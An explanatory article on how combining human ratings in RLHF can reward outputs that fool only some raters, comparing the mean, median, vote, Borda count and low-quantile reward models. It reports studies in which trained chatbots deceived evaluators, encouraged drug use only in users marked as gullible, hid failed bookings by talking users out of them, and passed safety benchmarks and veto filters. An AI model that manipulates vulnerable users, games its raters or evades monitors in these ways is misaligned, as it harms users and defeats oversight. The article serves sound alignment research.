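# Combining human ratings when an AI's outputs fool only some of the raters

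## What it means to fool only some raters, and five ways to combine their ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters often disagree, so a developer needs a rule for combining several ratings of one output into a single result, and that rule determines whose judgement the system learns to satisfy. The rule matters most when an output fools only some raters, because averaging their ratings may then reward the deception when a vote would not.

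### How ratings train a policy

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three steps. The developer first collects feedback by having the policy (the AI system being trained) answer prompts and having raters score the answers or say which of two they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those judgements and can score outputs that no human has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually repeat the cycle with fresh outputs.

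Most of this feedback consists of comparisons, which are usually turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the score of output y, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The formula uses the same r for every rater, so this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

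In the last step, the policy maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, the trained policy produces an output y with probability proportional to p(y) × e^(β·r(y)), where p(y) is the starting model's probability of producing y, r(y) is the reward for y, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward outputs. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small mistake in combining ratings can cause a large change in behaviour.

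### Fooled, lying and dissenting raters

A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities: whether an output is correct, how a person under time pressure rates it, and the reward used in training, which approximates the human rating. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose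 from 29.6% to 47.9%. The two models were small, with seven billion parameters each, but the evaluators were real people who earned a bonus for correct judgments.

A susceptible rater approves a certain kind of bad output that other raters would reject. A minority-targeted exploit is an output that earns undeserved approval from susceptible raters when they make up fewer than half of the raters. Much of what Wen and colleagues found in question-answering falls outside this definition, because the typical wrong answer convinced more than half of the evaluators. The programming figure falls just inside it. If most members of a panel (the set of raters who judge the same output or comparison) believe the wrong thing, no rule that counts raters equally can correct the panel's judgment.

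Whether a weakness is shared or uneven depends partly on its cause. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a booking assistant whose booking tool fails. No user can see the failure, so a whole panel of such users might well approve the lie that the booking went through. Other weaknesses vary from person to person. For example, some users of a chatbot therapist want encouragement in a bad habit and reward it, while others would rather hear a hard truth. Every rule for combining ratings needs some of them to be sound, and the panel has sound ratings only when the weakness is uneven.

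Raters can also give a bad output top marks without being fooled. Suppose three raters each give 10 out of 10 to a fluent, confident answer that contains an invented statistic. The first believes the statistic. The second, a liar, knows it is false but gives the 10 anyway, perhaps to steer the system towards saying such things. The third, a dissenter, also notices the error but thinks it trivial, and sincerely prefers a short, direct answer to a careful one that runs to a page. If someone pointed out the error, the fooled rater would lower the score, while the dissenter would keep the 10 and could defend it. The liar's score never reflected an opinion of the answer.

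Casper and colleagues distinguish three problems with different remedies: people whom a model misleads, people who poison the data, and a population too diverse for any single reward function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists the fluent wrong answer as an error to correct with fact-checking or expert labels, but says other tasks may have no single correct preference, since an answer one user finds thorough is too wordy for another.

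It is not always clear whether a rater has been fooled. Williams and colleagues count a liking for validation among the causes of bad feedback, but a rater who enjoys flattery and recognizes it as flattery is neither deceived nor dishonest. Calling that rater susceptible assumes that flattery is a defect, and someone has to decide whether it is before the word "bad" in the definition has a meaning. Unit tests determine what counts as bad on a programming problem, but most questions of tone or politics have no comparable standard, and the ratings alone cannot provide one.

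### The rules and their breakdown points

Suppose n raters give an output the ratings x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ be the same ratings in order of size.

- The mean is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle rating: the one at position (n + 1)/2 in the ordered list when n is odd, and the average of the two middle ones when n is even.
- The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest ratings and averages the rest: (sₖ₊₁ + … + sₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k).
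- The majority vote between outputs A and B goes to A if more than half of the raters put A above B, each rater counting once.

The trimmed mean includes two of the other methods as special cases. As Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) note in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, setting k to zero gives the ordinary mean, and the largest possible k gives a median. The majority vote differs from the other methods because it needs only comparisons, not numerical ratings. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments use it to reduce each set of conflicting preferences to a single label before fitting the reward model, discarding the margin as noise.

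Statisticians measure how much bad data a rule can tolerate by its breakdown point. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) defines this as the largest proportion of arbitrary corruption that still leaves the result bounded. The breakdown point is zero for the mean, because a single extreme rating can shift the average by any amount. It is k/n for the trimmed mean and just under one half for the median. With five raters and k = 1, the mean tolerates no corrupted ratings, the trimmed mean tolerates one, and the median tolerates two. Some authors instead use the smallest share that breaks the rule, which is always one rating more, so *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n. Majority vote has no breakdown point in this sense because its result is always bounded, but the result flips once more than half of the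 panel backs the wrong output.

Ratings from 1 to 10 are also bounded, so the concept of breakdown needs care here. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions one adaptation, which counts an estimate as broken when it reaches the edge of its permitted range, and adds that statisticians have disputed it. Even that criterion is too lenient for training, because an exploit only has to score higher than the sound answer, and a single rater on a panel of five can shift the mean by as much as 1.8 points.

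The theory behind breakdown points assumes an adversary. In the version that Oliveira and colleagues use, the adversary can look at all the honest data and then replace some of it with whatever does the most harm. This describes a liar better than a fooled rater, who isn't coordinating with anyone. But training pushes the policy towards outputs that raise ratings, and for an exploit, those are the outputs that most impress the susceptible raters. The resulting ratings can look much like the work of an adversary even when every rater is honest.

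Reliability weighting gives more weight to raters who agree more closely with the combined answer. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that do this in place of a plain average or vote, which ignores the quality of the raters. The best-known scheme for labels is the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the labels the raters gave.

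### One panel of five

Consider five raters who score a sound answer and an exploit from 1 to 10. The exploit fools raters 4 and 5.

| | Sound answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Rater 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Trimmed mean, one rating off each end | 6.67 | 7.0 |
| Median | 7 | 6 |
| Votes | 3 | 2 |

The exploit wins under the mean and the trimmed mean, and loses under the median and the vote. Raters 1, 2 and 3 correctly score it lower than the sound answer, by 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of four. Raters 4 and 5, who are fooled, score it higher by 3 and 4 points, for a total of seven. The exploit therefore has the higher mean, even though three of the five raters prefer the sound answer. If the fooled raters had given the exploit 8 instead of 10, they would have favored it by only three points in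 total, and the sound answer would have had the higher mean, 6.6 to 6.4.

So under the mean, a policy gains by getting the same two raters to score the exploit higher. That doesn't help it under the vote, because rater 4 counts once whether they gave the exploit an 8 or a 10, so the policy has to win over a third rater. If rater 2 also gave the exploit a 10, the protection would disappear all at once, because the vote would flip and the exploit's median would jump from 6 to 10.

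Trimming one rating from each end fails here because it removes only one of the two tens. The other is one of three remaining ratings, so the fooled share of the average falls only from 40% to 33%, and the exploit still leads by 0.33, down from 0.6. Oliveira and colleagues prove that if trimming takes fewer ratings from an end than were corrupted, the corrupted ones can still move the result without limit. If it takes at least as many, the result stays between two trimmed means of the clean data. On a bounded scale a lighter trim may be enough, but this isn't guaranteed, and to choose k safely the developer must know roughly how many raters an exploit will fool. Here it fools two of the five, and trimming two ratings from each end leaves only the median.

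Fooled raters affect even the median. The other three raters gave the exploit 5, 5 and 6, which have a median of 5. The two fooled raters' tens raised the panel's median to 6, but could not raise it further because 6 was the highest rating from an unfooled rater. This limit is useful only where the unfooled raters roughly agree that the output is poor.

Because the training step exponentiates the reward, these small leads can cause large changes in behaviour. Suppose the combined rating is the reward, β is 10, and the starting model produces the exploit once for every hundred sound answers. Under the mean, the exploit leads by 0.6, so training multiplies its frequency relative to the sound answer by e⁶, or about 400. The trained policy then produces the exploit about four times as often as the sound answer. Under the median, the exploit trails by a full point, so the same training almost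 eliminates it.

The vote and the median have two weaknesses. One is that a minority among all raters can, by chance, be a majority on a particular panel, and that panel will still reward the exploit. If 20% of a large pool is susceptible and the developer draws panels of five at random, about 6% of the panels will have three or more susceptible members. If 40% is susceptible, about 32% will.

The other is more serious because the minority is sometimes right. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise sees no value in them. Comparisons favour A, although the evaluator's average rating of B is higher, at 4. If two raters on a panel of five see B's value and three miss it, B gets two very high ratings and three low ones, as the exploit did.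 The median and the vote reject both, but here the mean would have correctly chosen B.

We should therefore ask of any way of combining ratings whether it withholds reward from the exploit, whose sincere judgement it discards in doing so, and whether training can change its weights. Training can't change the weights used by the mean, the vote, the median or the trimmed mean, because the developer fixes the formula in advance and the policy can influence only the ratings that go into it. Training can change reliability weights, because they are calculated from past ratings, and many of those ratings may be of the policy's own outputs.

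## A chatbot trained on user approval when 2% of users are gullible

Taking a median or a vote requires several ratings of the same output. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval usually gets only one, because nobody but the user sees the reply. Developers still have good reasons to want this feedback, since it is free, arrives continuously, and tracks customer satisfaction. Williams and colleagues, whose simulated booking assistant and chatbot therapist were described earlier, tested what such training does when a few users approve of bad advice.

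### The experiment

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and trained it on simulated approval in four settings. In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft. Booking-assistance is the setting with the hidden booking failure. In action-advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time. Users who go ahead enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings. In political-questions, the user's wording reveals their politics. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings.

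Language models also played the users. Most settings again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to take the user's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round the researchers collected 160 conversations, counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. KTO works from single labelled replies, so it doesn't need paired comparisons or a separate reward model. The next round used the updated chatbot.

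When every user was exploitable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged addictions, and the booking assistant falsely told users that their bookings had gone through. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version.

Not all therapy users would be open to exploitation, so the researchers divided them into "gameable" users, the susceptible raters here, and "non-gameable" ones. For a user tempted to overspend, they told the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision and that a non-gameable user would like to be advised against it. They also gave the chatbot notes about each user, in which Claude described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who make their own decisions.

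Even when only 2% of users were gullible, training produced a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the fraction of gullible users fell. They tested the 2% case only in therapy-talk.

In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a small change in the user's description reversed the chatbot's advice. A restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine and exhausted, asks whether he should take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, the chatbot told him he needed a small hit. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the chatbot praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation. The rest of his history was the same in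 both versions.

### Why the other 98% offer no protection

Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while every other user rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

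A policy that treats all users alike gets much higher approval by being honest, but one that can tell users apart does even better by giving deceptive replies only to the gullible ones. The average gain is only 0.12 points, but nothing offsets it, because the users who would object never see those replies.

Replacing the average with a median over all conversations would not help. The median conversation scores 8 whether the chatbot is honest with everyone or exploits the gullible 2%, so the median would neither reward nor penalize exploiting them. Taking the median for each output would not help either, because each output here has only one rater, unlike in the panel of five, and the median would just be that rater's score.

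Having a panel of five randomly chosen users judge every reply would change the result. An encouraging reply would get a median of 2 unless at least three of the five were gameable, which happens on about one panel in 13,000 when 2% of users are gameable. But the developer would have to show strangers a private conversation about addiction and ask them whether the reply was good for that user, rather than whether they would have liked it themselves.

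How the experiment selected its training data may have made a small minority more influential. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that picking the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations lets even a rare harmful strategy into the training data if it scores well. If a batch mirrors the population, about three of its 160 conversations involve a gameable user. Given the ratings in the table, an honest reply to any of these users would probably rank among the ten worst, so 2% of the users could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-down examples.

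### How the chatbot recognises a gameable user

With the ratings above, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected score only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a clue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to reach that level of confidence. The notes in therapy-talk contained such a clue because Claude had written a telling trait into every profile.

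Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" made the task too easy, so they varied the clue:

- They removed the notes and left the difference in the user's message. When it was fairly obvious there, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When it was subtle, the chatbot struggled to separate the users after one message but had no trouble after two.
- They made the only difference the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned this faster than it had learned to use gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
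- They gave both groups identical openings, so that only the conversation itself could reveal the user's type. The chatbot then made many mistakes: it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and in 20% of those with other users.

So almost any clue that distinguishes the two kinds of user can work, even one unrelated to vulnerability. But these variants used an even mix of the two. A weak clue is enough to make encouragement worthwhile when half of users are gullible, but it may not be when only 2% are. The researchers expect the error rates in the identical-openings test to depend on the mix. The 2% result therefore relies on clear notes about each user. The main uncertainty in applying it to a deployed chatbot is whether real users reveal their gullibility as clearly, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more evidence than a single message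 provides.

### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran their trained models through two published tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether it praises an argument or poem more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

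Targeting explains part of this, because nothing in the test prompts marks the user as gameable. But even the models trained with only gameable users often scored about the same as before, so the tests were also poor at measuring this kind of harm. Direct questions didn't reveal it either. A model that encouraged gameable users to take drugs answered, when asked in general terms, that recommending drug use was never excusable.

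Extra safety training made the harm harder to detect. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data, and this barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safety training was working.

### Adding a second rater with a veto

The most direct remedy for relying on one rater is to add another. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and veto it if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. They left vetoed conversations out of the training data, however much the user liked them.

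This rule is stricter than any in the panel of five. The median of two ratings is their average, so a delighted user could still outweigh a mildly worried judge. A veto in effect takes the lower of the two ratings, so an exploit is rewarded only if it fools both raters.

The researchers tried four versions of the veto. The first used a general question about harm, and the second used a long list of principles. The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed any reply that scored above 2. The fourth used the general question but trained the chatbot against vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and the benefits of the 1-to-5 scale and of training against vetoed replies did not add up when the two were combined.

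In booking-assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoided mentioning the error, which users disliked. The veto model often failed to block this behaviour, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The behaviour was arguably worse for oversight than false claims of success, since a traveller will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist but may never find out why the chatbot talked them out of one.

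GPT-4o-mini also measured the behaviour in this setting, using a separate prompt that asked specifically about nudging users not to book. The same model could therefore detect behaviour that it had passed when asked about harm in general. A second rater's usefulness depends on which behaviours the developer thinks to ask about, and training tends to produce behaviour that the questions don't cover.

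The failure in therapy-talk and political-questions was different. The veto model caught most of the bad conversations there, and those it passed were much less problematic than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers think it generalised from borderline cases, which the veto model had rated harmless, to open encouragement that the veto model would have blocked. A chatbot trained on filtered data can therefore still behave in ways the filter would reject.

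The researchers' transcripts for veto training come from models trained on vulnerable users' feedback. If only 2% of users were gullible, the veto model would have far fewer bad conversations to catch, but each one it missed could still teach the chatbot how to treat them.

### Follow-up experiments

No real people gave ratings during training. Williams and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to collect real ratings would be very costly and might be unethical. They also argue that their result matters as long as some small fraction of people give feedback like that of the gullible users. That assumption seems modest, but it leaves open whether the chatbot could identify those people.

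Eshuijs and colleagues reran three of the settings on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, again with simulated users, half of them gameable. They used a different training method, GRPO, which generates several replies to the same message and reinforces those that score above the others. A gameable user's rating of one reply is compared only with the same user's ratings of other replies, so the isolation of each rater is even clearer here.

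The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. In therapy-talk, larger models showed a smaller gap (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap). In action-advice and political-questions, they showed a larger one (0.81 and 0.72). Two features explained most of the difference between therapy-talk and action-advice. In therapy-talk, the chatbot played a therapist and had explicit notes on the user's vulnerability. In action-advice, it was a general assistant that had to infer gameability from how strongly the user sought validation in a message. When the researchers gave the action-advice chatbot the therapist's role and explicit notes, and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern was close to the one in therapy-talk. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning sign and to exploit a subtle one more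 effectively.

Real users aren't labeled as gullible or not, but this result suggests that more capable models may need less of a clue to tell them apart. However, the largest model in the study was small by current standards, and an even split of users again made the clue easy to use. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would exploit users, but a sycophancy benchmark did so in action-advice, where the exploit depended on working out what the user wanted to hear.

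Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether a biased minority of users makes a chatbot more dishonest in general. They simulated conversations with an AI therapist, varied the share of users who rewarded bad advice, and then gave the trained model an unrelated deception test. With KTO, the deception rate was 27.93% with no biased users, 31.10% with 10% and 32.17% when all were biased. The rise is small and uneven, with a dip to 30.18% at a 20% share. If it is real, the minority's ratings make the chatbot more deceptive with everyone, which would be easier for a developer to detect than deception targeted at particular users.

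Hu and colleagues call studies with real users the natural next step, but note that recruiting enough users is expensive and that finding truly biased ones raises privacy problems. Tests of the targeting result on real users are still hard to find.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which real users' approval contributed to bad behaviour in a deployed chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

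In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal was therefore one of several suspected causes.

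The pre-release checks missed the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the users' approval when it decided to launch the update.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to that process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and add an optional trial phase. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in how it used feedback. It did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period could help with users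 who later regret the advice they approved, but less with those who never find out it was bad.

The incident supports the general claim that optimising for user approval can make a chatbot worse, but it is poor evidence about a susceptible minority. OpenAI didn't break down its published results by kind of user, so the extra approval may have come from a few enthusiastic people or from a mild preference for flattery among most users. The flattery was also part of ChatGPT's default personality, and the company noticed it within days. Behaviour that targeted only susceptible users would be much harder to spot, because 2% of users would barely change an average, even though 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would be ten million people.

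OpenAI reported that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. This comes closer to what the therapy chatbot did, since that chatbot identified gameable users through memory. But a chatbot that remembers more about someone also has more to flatter them about, so the observation doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable users.

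### When the policy doesn't know its rater

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited because a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output. It therefore can't tailor an exploit to that person and can learn only exploits that work on average across all annotators. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversation themselves, because they then give the model clues about themselves, as users do.

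When ratings are averaged, an exploit aimed at anonymous raters raises the average rating only if the share of susceptible raters times the points each adds exceeds the share of other raters times the points each deducts. If 2% are susceptible, each must add more than 49 times what each of the others deducts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rating can rise by at most 9 points, so the exploit fails if the other raters deduct even a fifth of a point. Anonymity is therefore strong protection against exploits aimed at a very small group, but much weaker against those aimed at a large minority. If 40% of the raters are susceptible, each need only add more than one and a half times what each of the others deducts, as in the panel of five.

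## Reward models fitted to pooled preferences, majority labels and lower quantiles

In the panel of five, the exploit won under the mean because the two fooled raters gave it tens. Comparisons don't record strength of feeling, so here they favour the sound answer by three to two. Developers fit most reward models to comparisons, but pooled training gives the majority only part of the protection a vote would, because one set of scores has to fit all the comparisons at once, including those with other outputs.

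### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the instructions the rater was following, a lapse of attention, or a fact the rater knew. When developers pool comparisons anonymously, the rater's identity and susceptibility to an exploit are also hidden context. The reward model is trained on pairs of outputs and the raters' choices, with no record of whether each rater was fooled.

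Let p(a, b) be the share of choices between outputs a and b that favor a, across all hidden contexts. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over every output b in the pool, with a's comparison against itself counted as one half. It measures how often a is chosen over an output drawn at random from the pool. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked lower on each ballot.

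Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks outputs by their Borda counts. The best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each output as it had, so an output with more wins over the whole pool must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores changes the scores but not their order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

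The top option in this ranking can differ from the majority's choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model fitted to their comparisons scores red highest, although three of the five people put blue first.

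The same rankings could arise from an exploit (red), a sound answer (blue) and a clumsier version of the exploit (green):

| | Raters 1–3 | Raters 4–5, fooled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Sound answer | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| Clumsier exploit | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives the exploit a reward about 0.31 higher than the sound answer's. That gap implies that 58% of raters prefer the exploit, but only 40% do. If β is 10, as in the earlier example, training then multiplies the ratio of exploits to sound answers by about 21.

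Without the clumsier exploit, the sound answer would win by three to two. Adding it reverses the result, even though no rater changes how they rank the other two answers. Voting theorists call this a clone effect, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. It also notes that the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable as a second choice. The winning exploit benefits because the raters it didn't fool still ranked it second.

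An exploit can win the Borda count by fooling only a small minority of raters. Suppose a share s of raters prefers every version of the exploit to every sound answer, the rest prefer every sound answer, and all raters agree on the order within each kind. The best exploit then gets a higher Borda count than the best sound answer whenever s exceeds the share of sound answers in the pool. The exploit has to fool a majority of raters if half the pool is sound, but just over 10% if only one output in ten is sound. Developers usually sample the pool from the model itself, so a small minority has the most influence on questions that the model rarely answers well.

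The Borda count also rewards tactical lying. Suppose raters 4 and 5 want the exploit to win but privately rank the sound answer second. If they report this ranking honestly, the sound answer wins by 8 points to 7. If they instead rank the sound answer last, as in the table above, the exploit wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive whenever a developer pools their comparisons in the standard way.

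Pooling does less damage when raters differ only by noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output's value, the reward model generally ranks outputs by their average value. An exploit breaks this condition because susceptible raters all misjudge it in the same direction.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda result as the first step in analysing what a reward model learns from a crowd with differing aims, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) treats the result as established. The main qualification to the result concerns comparisons that have only one label each.

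### Scoring outputs by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that output a beats output b is Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, it assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions are trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A wide distribution is meant to show that the output's value depends on hidden context, and even unlimited data would not narrow it.

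The developer can then score each output by a low quantile of its distribution, such as the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For the panel of five, the closest equivalent is the lowest rating, which is 6 for the sound answer and 5 for the exploit. If the exploit also fooled rater 2, it would win the vote and have the higher median, but its lowest rating would still be 5. Scoring by a low quantile can therefore withhold reward from an exploit that fools most raters, as long as a few rate it low. But a few mistaken or hostile raters can also give a sound answer a low score.

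The researchers tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful material. They used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. In the original data, the instruction a rater had followed could be inferred from the type of prompt, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then fitted reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of one safe and one jailbroken response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the jailbroken response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, the model gave the higher score to the response that human raters judged more helpful.

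| Training labels | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten-score distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
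| Both | Ten-score distribution, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best low-quantile model preferred 25 of the 187 jailbroken responses, compared with 47 for the ordinary model trained on the same labels, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The model trained only on harmlessness labels resisted jailbreaks better, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The predicted distributions also showed that the labels were mixed. In the version that predicts normal distributions, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and 53% with both combined.

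These results support the method when raters disagree because half of them are following a different instruction. The experiment did not include a fooled minority, which would be smaller than half. The researchers also scored fixed pairs of responses without training a policy. During training, a policy might find outputs that some raters would hate but for which the reward model predicts a narrow distribution. The low quantile would then offer no protection against those outputs.

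Comparisons alone also can't always recover even the average of a distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose output a is worth 0 to everyone, and output b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, so b is better on average by 1. If b is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, it is worse on average by 1. Half the raters choose b in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish the two with any amount of comparison data. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method estimates the distribution accurately. The predicted low quantile may therefore depend heavily on the shape that the developer assumes for the distribution.

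### Majority labels before fitting

A developer with several labels for each comparison can take a majority vote before fitting the reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) analysed this small change in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Ordinary training treats a three-to-two split as five separate comparisons, whereas voting first turns it into one comparison, won by the majority's choice.

They proved that this restores several properties that pooled training lacks when each rater gives a complete, consistent ranking of all the outputs for a prompt:

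- Majority consistency: an output that more than half of the raters rank first gets the highest reward.
- Condorcet consistency: an output that beats every other output by majority vote, called the Condorcet winner, gets the highest reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow it.

The proof works because the reward model now ranks outputs by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). In the example with the clumsier exploit, the sound answer beats both rivals, the exploit beats one and the clumsier exploit beats none. Adding copies of the exploit would not help it, since every copy would also lose to the sound answer three to two.

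These guarantees don't cover every case. There may be no Condorcet winner, because most raters can prefer a to b, most b to c, and most c to a. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three raters, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. If an exploit, a sound answer and a third output form a cycle, all three get the same reward because each beats one of the others. The proof also assumes that the reward model can give each output any score. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, pairwise majority consistency still holds but the other properties do not.

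Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, so a three-to-two vote has the same effect on training as a unanimous one. If the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the reward model can always improve its fit by widening the gaps between scores, and the gaps grow until a penalty on large scores or an early end to training stops them. The resulting exaggerated lead goes to the sound answer when a narrow majority of the panel sees through the exploit, and to the exploit when a narrow majority is fooled.

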